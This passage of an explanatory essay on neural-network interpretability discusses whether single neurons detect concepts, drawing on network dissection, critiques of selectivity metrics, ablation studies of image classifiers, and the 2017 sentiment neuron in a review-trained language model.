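where *e*ᵢ is the direction that consists of neuron *i* alone and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum, so the expression is just the activation of neuron *i*. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a list of random weights *v* and collected the pictures with the highest values of ⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩. These pictures also seemed to belong together.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in AlexNet. For MNIST, they published four rows of digits for single neurons and four for random directions. One neuron favoured digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The rows of photographs for AlexNet also looked coherent for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that the information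 lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single neurons have no special status in it.

Szegedy and colleagues did not include the 2012 network in this experiment, but they used it elsewhere in the paper, under the name "QuocNet", to test adversarial examples. These are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network give the wrong answer. They trained a classifier to recognise cars from the activations of QuocNet's last layer, then found tiny changes to car pictures that made the classifier miss the cars. The layer therefore contained information about cars that a classifier could use, although not very robustly. The test did not show whether the cat neuron was better than a random direction.

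Random directions might produce coherent rows because pictures with the highest value of any weighted sum tend to have high activations on the same heavily weighted neurons, so they're likely to have something in common. A viewer can usually name it, especially if the name can be as loose as "round stroke". The result is therefore a good argument against relying on top pictures. Le and colleagues' 48 top pictures of faces are weaker evidence than they look, because a random direction might have produced an equally uniform set. But Szegedy and colleagues judged their rows by eye and didn't measure how many other pictures of the same kind each direction missed, so they didn't show that random directions detect concepts as well as single neurons do.

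Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, made that measurement. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each convolutional neuron, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the parts of each picture where the neuron was above it. They then compared the marked area *M* with the area *L* that people had labelled with a concept, adding up the pixels over all the pictures:

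$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L|}{\sum |M\cup L|}$$

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Zhou and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the ratio was above 0.04, which is a very low threshold. If the neuron marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is 0.042. The best detectors in their larger networks, for buses and aeroplanes, scored above 0.25, which in the same example means an overlap of more than 40 pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

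They then tested whether the choice of single neurons matters by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons. A rotation replaces every neuron with a weighted sum of all the neurons, without losing any information. For example, suppose that neuron C has the value 2 when a picture contains a cat and D has the value 2 when it contains a dog, and that they are otherwise 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

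| Picture | C | D | (C + D)/√2 | (C − D)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Armchair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither new quantity is a cat detector, because the sum is the same for a cat as for a dog, and the difference is the same for a cat and a dog together as for an armchair. A later layer can still recover C exactly by adding the two quantities and dividing by √2.

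Randomly rotating AlexNet's layer left 80% fewer concepts with a detector. If single neurons were no better than random directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but left their number about the same. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell substantially in both.

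The rotation didn't make the layer less useful for classification, because the next layer can undo it. To check that training can also cope with a rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues kept the lower layers of a scene-recognition AlexNet fixed and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. So a network can perform well without neurons that match human concepts, and by finding such neurons we learn something about the network that we can't learn from its accuracy.

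The two papers disagree mainly because they measured differently. Zhou and colleagues found rotated directions, such as one for heads, whose top pictures looked very consistent but which overlapped less with the labelled areas across the full dataset. I would expect this if Szegedy and colleagues' rows of pictures were accurate but unrepresentative. I think the later evidence is stronger, at least for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, because it covers every neuron and doesn't depend on someone's impression of a few pictures.

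Single neurons may not be equally special in every network. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, even though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suggest that the rescaling lets training rotate the layer freely. They also examined twelve networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring grey pictures or solving jigsaw puzzles. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. None of the twelve used Le and colleagues' method, whose training penalty acts on individual neurons, so the 2012 network may have been different. Rotating its top layer and searching again for cats would have shown whether its individual neurons were special.

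Zhou and colleagues also measured how further training changes the neurons in AlexNet. When they took a version trained on objects and trained it further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer kept the same concept. One neuron changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When they trained a scene version further on objects, 135 neurons kept their concept. The neurons in the 2012 network may also have changed when it was later trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, so a cat neuron found before that training may no longer be one afterwards.

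### Different measures of selectivity in AlexNet

The phrase "object detector" became common for hidden neurons after Zhou and colleagues used it in 2015 for neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. The network had not been given labels for objects, but some of its neurons seemed to respond to things like beds and lamps. The researchers showed people the 60 pictures that activated each neuron most and asked what the pictures had in common. They counted a neuron as an object detector if at least 75% of the pictures fitted the description.

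The people chose the description after seeing the pictures, which makes a good fit easier to get. As with the lamp neuron described earlier, we can learn little about the hit rate from 60 top pictures.

Gale and colleagues compared this measure with several others on the same neurons. One member of the group was Bowers, the psychologist who had defended grandmother cells in 2009, so at least one of the researchers would presumably have been pleased to find very selective neurons. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 pictures that it classified correctly, about 720 for each of the 1,000 categories. They examined 233 neurons in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first of the two large layers after it (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). These are the main measures they compared:

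| Measure | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Requires every picture in the category to activate the neuron more than every other picture | How close a neuron comes, since one stray picture is enough to fail |
| Precision | Share of the 60 top pictures that belong to one category | The rest of the category |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | Compares the average activation inside and outside the category | How activations vary around those averages |
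| Network dissection | Overlap between the neuron's strongest responses and labelled areas | Weaker responses, and concepts without labels |
| Activation maximisation | People try to recognise an object in an artificial picture that excites the neuron | Responses to ordinary pictures |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | Count the pictures above a threshold inside and outside the category | Other thresholds, unless researchers try them too |

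Two of the measures, precision and class-conditional mean selectivity, made neurons look much more selective than they were. When Gale and colleagues treated the highest-scoring neurons as detectors for whole categories, the neurons had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. In an earlier version of the work, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues had already found no neuron in AlexNet that met the localist standard.

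Failing the localist standard alone wouldn't mean much, because a single mislabelled photograph can disqualify a neuron. The hit rates are more telling.

Gale and colleagues used only pictures that AlexNet classified correctly, which makes low hit rates more informative. If a supposed lamp neuron stays below its threshold for most of the lamp pictures, AlexNet must have classified those pictures correctly without a strong response from that neuron. Other neurons supplied the information, or this one contributed through weak responses. A low hit rate on misclassified pictures would be easier to dismiss, since the whole network might have failed to detect the lamp.

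Class-conditional mean selectivity has a different problem. Let *a* be the neuron's average activation for pictures in its best category and *b* its average for all other pictures. The score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The score is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the neuron is silent outside the category (for activations that are never negative). Suppose a neuron is silent for nine lamps in ten, has the value 10 for the tenth, and averages 0.1 on other pictures. Its average for lamps is 1, so the score is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82. This score is high even though the neuron misses 90% of lamps.

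A neuron can also score well despite many false alarms. Suppose its value is 10 for every lamp and for 1% of the other pictures, and 0 for the rest. Then *a* is 10, *b* is 0.1 and the score is 0.98. In Gale and colleagues' dataset, this neuron would respond to 720 lamps and about 7,200 pictures of other things, so only 9% of its responses would be to lamps.

The score can also be far too low. If a neuron's activation is 11 for every lamp and 10 for everything else, a threshold of 10.5 separates the lamps perfectly, but the score is only 1/21, or about 0.05. The formula also doesn't make sense for neurons with negative activations, such as those in the 2012 network. Le and colleagues' face neuron tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for other pictures. If the averages were 1 and −1, the formula would divide by zero.

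Gale and colleagues report false alarms of more than 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the pictures above the threshold belong to other categories. This figure is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate defined earlier. A neuron that responds to all 720 lamps and to 10% of the other pictures would also have a figure above 99%, although it separates lamps from most other pictures.

Gale and colleagues also tested neurons that other researchers had called object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers that came after AlexNet. They again found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, so the problem isn't limited to AlexNet. These networks all learned from labelled images, unlike the 2012 network. Le and colleagues also used a better measure than the top-60 method, since their accuracy figure covers every test picture. But the later results make the cat neuron's weakness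 as a detector less surprising, because neurons in networks trained on labelled categories also detect those categories poorly.

### Is a partial detector still useful?

Researchers who study individual neurons can reply that a hidden neuron doesn't have to detect a category by itself. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that the neurons of a scene classifier show how it breaks down the task of recognising a scene into visual concepts that matter for that scene. On this view, a neuron that responds to some beds can help the network recognise bedrooms even if it misses most beds, because later layers combine its output with that of many other neurons.

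Simple arithmetic supports the general idea. Take ten neurons, each of which responds to 30% of lamps and 2% of other pictures. Suppose that their errors are independent and that the next layer outputs "lamp" whenever at least two of them respond. The chance that at least two respond to a lamp is

$$1-0.7^{10}-10\times0.3\times0.7^{9}\approx 0.85$$

Replacing 0.3 with 0.02 and 0.7 with 0.98 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. The combination catches 85% of lamps, with slightly fewer false alarms than any one of the neurons. Real neurons would do worse, because their errors are rarely independent. If all ten responded to the same 30% of lamps, combining them wouldn't improve the hit rate.

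Gale and colleagues' findings are compatible with this reply. They show that it's misleading to call such a neuron a lamp detector, but not that the network has no use for it. To find out how much a classifier relies on a neuron, researchers have to delete it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports tests of this kind.

ImageNet's categories are also an imperfect test of what a neuron detects. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things, so a neuron that correctly responds to a lamp next to a sofa is counted as a false alarm if the label is "sofa". A neuron for lampshades would miss desk lamps without shades, so its hit rate for lamps would be low even if it detected lampshades very well. Zhou and colleagues' pixel labels reduce the first problem, because several labels can apply to one picture, and their dataset includes parts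 and materials as well as whole objects. But their method can only match neurons to the concepts in their list, and it gives each neuron only the best-matching label, even when several fit. One neuron in GoogLeNet, for example, responded to both horses and dogs.

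## What happens when single units are deleted from image networks

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured what the networks lost. One group concluded that selective neurons matter no more than others, while another concluded that they are crucial for recognising particular classes. Their data mostly agree, and the groups differ largely over which losses to count.

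### Does selectivity predict the damage?

A large network can memorise its training pictures even if someone has shuffled the labels, leaving no pattern to learn. Other networks generalise, meaning they find patterns that also work on new pictures. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) suspected that a memorising network has to use more of its capacity than one that generalises, so deleting a random neuron is more likely to harm its performance.

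"On the importance of single directions for generalization" tested a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Before training, the researchers shuffled different shares of the labels. After training, they set more and more neurons to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. Networks that had learned shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer neurons were removed.

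The difference also appeared among 200 networks trained on the ordinary, unshuffled CIFAR-10 labels, where the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. (A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the networks in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Networks that generalise well therefore tend to depend less on any few neurons, whatever those neurons respond to.

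Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective neurons matter more than others to a network's performance. They scored each neuron's class-conditional mean selectivity, deleted the neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to raise error less. Nearly all of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective neurons did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

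CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation also withstood deletion better than those trained without it, and their neurons were less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and warned that methods for understanding networks through such neurons "may be misleading". They listed Le and colleagues' 2012 paper among the works that had drawn attention to selective neurons. But they measured selectivity only for the classes the network had to output, and noted that their results might not extend to neurons selective for other features.

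### One class among a thousand

A loss averaged over every class barely registers damage to one of them. Suppose that a network sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and that the test set has 50 pictures of each. The network gets 45 of the 50 lamps right and an average of 30 in each of the other 999 classes. We then delete a neuron that only helps with lamps, and the network recognises just five of them:

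| Network | Lamps right, of 50 | All pictures right, of 50,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 45 | 30,015 | 60.03% |
| Without the lamp neuron | 5 | 29,975 | 59.95% |
| Same, if 30 pictures once mistaken for lamps are now right | 5 | 30,005 | 60.01% |
| Without a neuron that helps every class a little | 44 | 29,015 | 58.03% |

Deleting the lamp neuron ruins accuracy on the lamp class but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 points, and gains in other classes can offset most of that loss. Deleting the neuron in the last row loses one correct picture in every class. This lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, 25 times as much, although no single class suffers badly. Ranking neurons by overall damage will therefore tend to put unselective neurons first, even if the selective ones are essential for particular classes.

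Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba made this argument in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They deleted neurons one at a time from versions of AlexNet and an 18-layer network trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, they found a neuron that responds to beds. Setting its output to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Deleting a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

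These were striking cases, but for more than half of the neurons in that layer, deleting the neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. In the three convolutional layers the researchers examined in this network, no deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The worst-hit class can mislead, because even random damage will hit one of 365 classes harder than the rest. Zhou's team controlled for this by rotating the layer as in the network dissection work, deleting random directions instead of neurons, and undoing the rotation. Deleting random directions did less damage to the worst-hit classes than deleting neurons did, so picking the worst class after the fact can't explain the whole effect.

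Gale and colleagues point out that the two sides had used different measures of selectivity, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. But in this experiment, Zhou's team used the same score as Morcos and colleagues and confirmed that it doesn't predict large overall losses. The loss in the worst-hit class, however, was larger for more selective neurons. So the two groups differed mainly in how they measured damage.

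Zhou's team measured how well a neuron's selectivity for each class predicts which class will suffer most when the neuron is deleted. They trained a simple classifier on neurons from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on neurons from two other copies. It picked the right class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Because the prediction was still wrong for most neurons, a label such as "bed neuron" is only a clue to what the network will lose without that neuron.

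### Ski resorts and church doors

A class usually depends on several neurons. When Zhou's team deleted the five most important neurons for a class, accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40 points. Deleting the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* takes this further with VGG-16, trained on the same 365 scene classes. Bau's team worked on the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons. They ranked the neurons by how much each one's deletion hurt a particular class on training pictures, then measured the effect of deleting groups of them on other pictures. To score a class, they used a balanced test of telling it apart from all the others, in which guessing gives 50%:

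| Neurons kept in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced score makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, deleting a class's top 20 neurons reduced its score to 53.0%, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

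The four neurons most important for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A snow neuron should also respond to other snowy scenes, so its class selectivity could be modest even if it responds only to snow. Bau's team found that neurons important to many classes tend to match human concepts better than neurons important to only one class or none. Morcos and colleagues had not tested how well neurons match such concepts, because they measured selectivity only for output classes.

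Bau's team also studied a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case outdoor scenes with churches. In one of its layers, they found the 20 neurons that best matched trees and set their outputs to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and parts that trees had hidden became visible. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other neurons could also produce trees.

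The researchers then held 20 door neurons at a high value in chosen parts of the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. These neurons help cause doors, but their effect depends on the rest of the network.

This is stronger evidence than a deletion alone, because the researchers could both remove an object and add one. However, it concerns groups of 20 neurons rather than single ones. In a generator of kitchen scenes, Bau's team found that the activation of one window neuron predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator also made some large windows without activating it.

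### Training networks to do without selective neurons

Deleting a neuron shows how a network copes without something it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\bar S$$

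where *S̄* is the neurons' selectivity, averaged within each layer and then over the layers. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The score is the one Morcos had used in 2018, and the researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 copies of each network for every setting:

| Network and pictures | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
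|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| Network similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 10 | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity was much worse for the networks. Their accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell even with the smallest reward tested, and dropped to about 25% with a strong one.

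A network could make single neurons less selective by moving the selectivity to other directions, as happens when someone rotates a layer. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sum of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Those layers apparently still had directions that separated the classes about as well as before, although their individual neurons were less selective.

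The experiment shows that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. It doesn't show that ordinary networks make no use of their selective neurons, since those networks weren't trained to work without them. A network with an average selectivity of 0.12 could also contain a few very selective neurons among many unselective ones.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggested that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. Selectivity may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network could work without it.

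### Why deletion can mislead

Deletion understates a neuron's role if other neurons carry the same information. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, can encourage this duplication because it makes relying on any one neuron risky. Morcos and colleagues found that their dropout networks lost little training accuracy until the share of deleted neurons exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. When Zhou's team applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, deleting any single neuron in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most.

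Researchers can get around redundancy by deleting several neurons together or by deleting a whole direction. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger that found no benefit of selectivity when deleting neurons one at a time, but a mild benefit when deleting many. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that, in a small language model, removing a neuron that distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from content words had a negligible effect on the predictions. Removing the corresponding direction, and with it the contributions of all the neurons that shared it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

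Later layers can also make up for a missing neuron. Suppose neurons A and C both have the value 3 for every cat. In the next layer, one neuron copies A, another computes C − A and turns negative results into zero, and the output is the sum of the two. The output is 3 + 0 = 3 with A and 0 + 3 = 3 without it. Deleting A therefore doesn't change the output for cats, even though the intact network used A for every one of them.

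Deleting a neuron can lower a class's score without changing accuracy, even when no other neuron duplicates it or compensates for its loss, because a classifier outputs whichever class has the highest total score. If "lamp" leads the next class by 5 points and the deleted neuron contributed 3 points to the "lamp" score, the classifier still outputs "lamp".

The opposite error occurs when an unusual replacement value adds noise. When Pochinkov and colleagues deleted half of the attention neurons in their image classifier, accuracy fell from 80.3% to about 49% with zeros or averages as replacements, and to 39% with activations taken from random pixels. The poor choice of replacement therefore lowered accuracy by another ten points.

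Setting neurons to zero could have affected the comparison between selective and unselective neurons. A very selective neuron is already close to zero for most pictures, so setting it to zero changes little outside its preferred class. A neuron that had the value 5 for every picture would carry no information about the picture, and setting it to its average would do no harm. But the next layer would have been trained with the 5 as an input, so setting the neuron to zero could do a lot of damage to every class. Zero ablation would then exaggerate the importance of this unselective neuron.

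Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation for their correlations. In CIFAR-10 networks, they also found that replacing neurons' activations with their averages did more harm than setting them to zero, which suggests that most of those neurons' activations are normally near zero. They deleted neurons in groups for that comparison, so it doesn't rule out a few neurons whose activations aren't normally near zero and that weaken the correlation.

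A gentler test replaces the neuron's value with its value on a different, realistic input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method in a language model with setting the value to zero or to an average. With all three methods, neurons selected for a type of task mattered more to that task than neurons selected for others. The realistic replacements did the most damage, because they pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. An ablation result is more convincing if it holds across different methods.

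### What each side can claim

Morcos, Leavitt and their colleagues have good evidence that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, and that image classifiers can do without much of that selectivity. Finding a neuron that responds to one class therefore doesn't show that the network depends on it. But the evidence doesn't show that selective neurons do nothing, because losing one class in a thousand would barely change these overall measures.

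Zhou and Bau have shown that some neurons contribute far more to particular classes than other neurons do, and more than random directions do. Their results don't support the idea that each class has one neuron of its own. Deleting the bed neuron lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points, and 20 neurons had to be deleted to bring accuracy on ski resorts close to chance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some neurons were important to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none.

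A useful deletion test of the 2012 cat neuron would therefore have removed it from a classifier built on its network, both alone and together with related neurons, and measured accuracy on the cat categories separately.

### Newer deletion experiments

Later researchers have mostly deleted groups of neurons. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. They found the neurons that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and then trained a simple readout to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When they set all the neurons in one of these groups to zero, accuracy fell much more for some categories than for others. The pattern of losses differed from group to group, with an average correlation of only 0.02 between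 the patterns. A network can therefore develop groups of neurons with distinct roles even when it is trained without category labels.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a model that handles pictures, sound and text, with its neurons arranged so that those with similar responses lie close together. Suppressing a cluster selectively impaired the model's perception, and stimulating a cluster biased its perception. This organisation can appear even when the individual neurons are not very selective. In the face cluster, the average response to faces was only about a third of a standard deviation higher than the response to other things.

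Deleting selective neurons also affects classes that share them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio model, deleting 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop. Such gains can hide losses in an overall average.

*UnAct* (2026) describes a way to make an image classifier forget a class by turning down the neurons, in a layer of 512, that are most active for that class. In the dataset with the fewest classes, the chosen neurons' share of the activation was 4.38 times as large for that class as for the others. The ratio fell to 3.19 and then 2.54 in datasets with more classes. Removing one class without harming the rest becomes harder as more classes share the same neurons.

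A few neurons can be vital to a model for reasons unrelated to any one concept. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons in large image-and-language models by how active they are and how strongly they affect the model's error, regardless of what they respond to. Deleting a small set of the top-ranked neurons made the models collapse. By contrast, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested features that a second network had extracted from an aircraft classifier's activations. Each feature was a direction in those activations rather than a single neuron. Suppressing one selected feature at a time across the whole image never changed the predicted aircraft.

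## The sentiment neuron of 2017 and its removal

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a concept neuron in a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. Like the cat network, but unlike most of the image classifiers in the deletion experiments, the model had learned without labels. Even without labels to show which product reviews were favourable, one of its 4,096 neurons tends to have a different value in favourable reviews than in hostile ones.

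This neuron's value affects the prediction of every later character, so researchers can test the neuron by changing its value and reading the text the model generates. The cat neuron didn't allow this kind of test.

### Predicting reviews one byte at a time

Radford and colleagues wanted to know why networks that learned from unlabelled text did worse on many tasks than networks trained on labels. They suspected that the text was often unsuitable. One well-known method had learned from novels, but researchers tested it on reviews of consumer goods, among other things. Radford and colleagues therefore chose training text close to the task they cared about: 82 million Amazon product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes in total. (In English text, one byte is usually one character.)

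After each byte, the model outputs a probability for every possible next byte. Training raises the probability of the byte that actually follows. The researchers trained the model on one pass through the reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. The trained model scored 1.12 bits per byte, which is equivalent to giving the correct byte a probability of 46% every time, since 2 to the power −1.12 is about 0.46.

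The model is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the long short-term memory network. An LSTM processes text in order and carries a set of numbers forward from each byte to the next. Every unit stores one number *c*, called its cell state, and updates it like this:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,u_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The gates *f*, *i* and *o* lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old value remains, the input gate *i* sets how much of a new value *u* is added, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives as *h*. Suppose a unit has the value 0.8 after some praise, and the next word gives *f* = 0.9, *i* = 0.5 and *u* = −1. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.22. With *f* at 1 and *i* at 0, the value would have stayed at 0.8, which is how an LSTM can keep a value over many characters.

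An ordinary LSTM computes the gates and *u* from the current byte *x* and the previous outputs *h* of all the units. The multiplicative version first combines the two:

$$m_t=(W_x x_t)\odot(W_h h_{t-1})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and *m* replaces the previous outputs in the rest of the calculation. The current byte therefore rescales everything that comes from earlier text, so a full stop and the letter "t" can change the same state in quite different ways. Radford and colleagues chose this design because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials.

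### How a probe exposed the unit

To use the model as a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues ran it through a whole review and recorded the final cell states of all 4,096 units. They then fitted a linear probe to these numbers, using reviews labelled positive or negative. If *x* is the list of cell states for review *n*, *y* is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and threshold, the probe minimises

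$$\sum_n \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot x_n+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The first part is small when the probe confidently gives the right answers. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the weights. The researchers used it because, with very few labelled examples, it worked better than the more common L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights.

An L1 penalty leaves many weights at exactly zero. OpenAI's public announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the researchers noticed the probe used surprisingly few units, looked more closely, and found one that predicted sentiment very well by itself.

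An L1 probe can give a unit zero weight even if the unit carries information about sentiment. For example, suppose unit A is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while units B and C are each 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones, so any of the three separates the reviews perfectly. To give positive reviews a score of 2, the probe can put a weight of 2 on A, for a penalty of 2, or a weight of 4 on B, for a penalty of 4. The L1 probe will use A alone. An L2 probe would reach the same score with the smallest penalty by using weights of about 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, because squaring penalizes large weights disproportionately. An L1 probe is therefore good for finding the strongest unit but poor for checking whether other units also encode sentiment.

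### One unit against 4,096

Radford and colleagues tested the unit on IMDB, a large collection of film reviews. They classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly using a threshold on that unit alone. A probe on all 4,096 units got 92.88%. One earlier method, trained on labelled reviews, had reached 91.87%, and the best result at the time was 94.09%.

Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The sentiment neuron's accuracy was therefore 42 points above its baseline, compared with ten for the cat neuron. Its values for positive and negative reviews formed two clearly separate humps. The test is fairly easy in one respect, because the dataset leaves out reviews with middling ratings.

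Radford and colleagues inferred from the 0.58-point gap that almost all the information the model retains about sentiment is in "the very compact form of a single scalar", meaning one number. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

Chada (2017), who was outside OpenAI, checked the unit on a collection of about 600,000 Yelp reviews in the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, using the released model. An L1 probe gave one unit, number 2388, a much larger weight than the rest. Classifying reviews as favourable when this unit's value was positive was about 93.67% accurate, compared with about 94.86% for the best probe on all the units. Chada describes the single-unit result as needing no training, which is true of the threshold, but he used labelled reviews to find the unit, just as Le and colleagues used labelled images of cats to find the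 cat neuron.

These results are good evidence that the unit responds to sentiment in reviews, but they don't show whether it responds to anything else. Radford and colleagues published no search for other kinds of text that raise or lower its activation. They did find that the whole model did poorly on sentences describing pictures, which they attributed to its training only on reviews. The unit may not represent the same thing in a legal contract or a news report as it does in a review.

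The unit also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Chada shows a Yelp review that opens sarcastically, complains at length and ends by praising a different restaurant. The unit's activation was positive for the sarcasm, correctly negative for the complaints, and positive again for the praise of the competitor. In another review it stayed positive throughout, despite clearly negative phrases.

### Setting the unit by hand

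A language model can also generate text by repeatedly picking a next byte according to its own probabilities and adding it to the text. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the unit's output *h* at 1 or at −1 for every byte. The model produced reviews that recommended trousers and praised a hammock when the output was 1, and reviews that complained about blank packages and broken products when it was −1.

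This clamping experiment shows that the unit influences the model's output, which high accuracy alone could not show. However, the researchers published five samples for each setting and did not count how often the method worked. Every negative sample they drew contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. One contains a statement that a product is great, followed by complaints about it. The researchers suggested that this might be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

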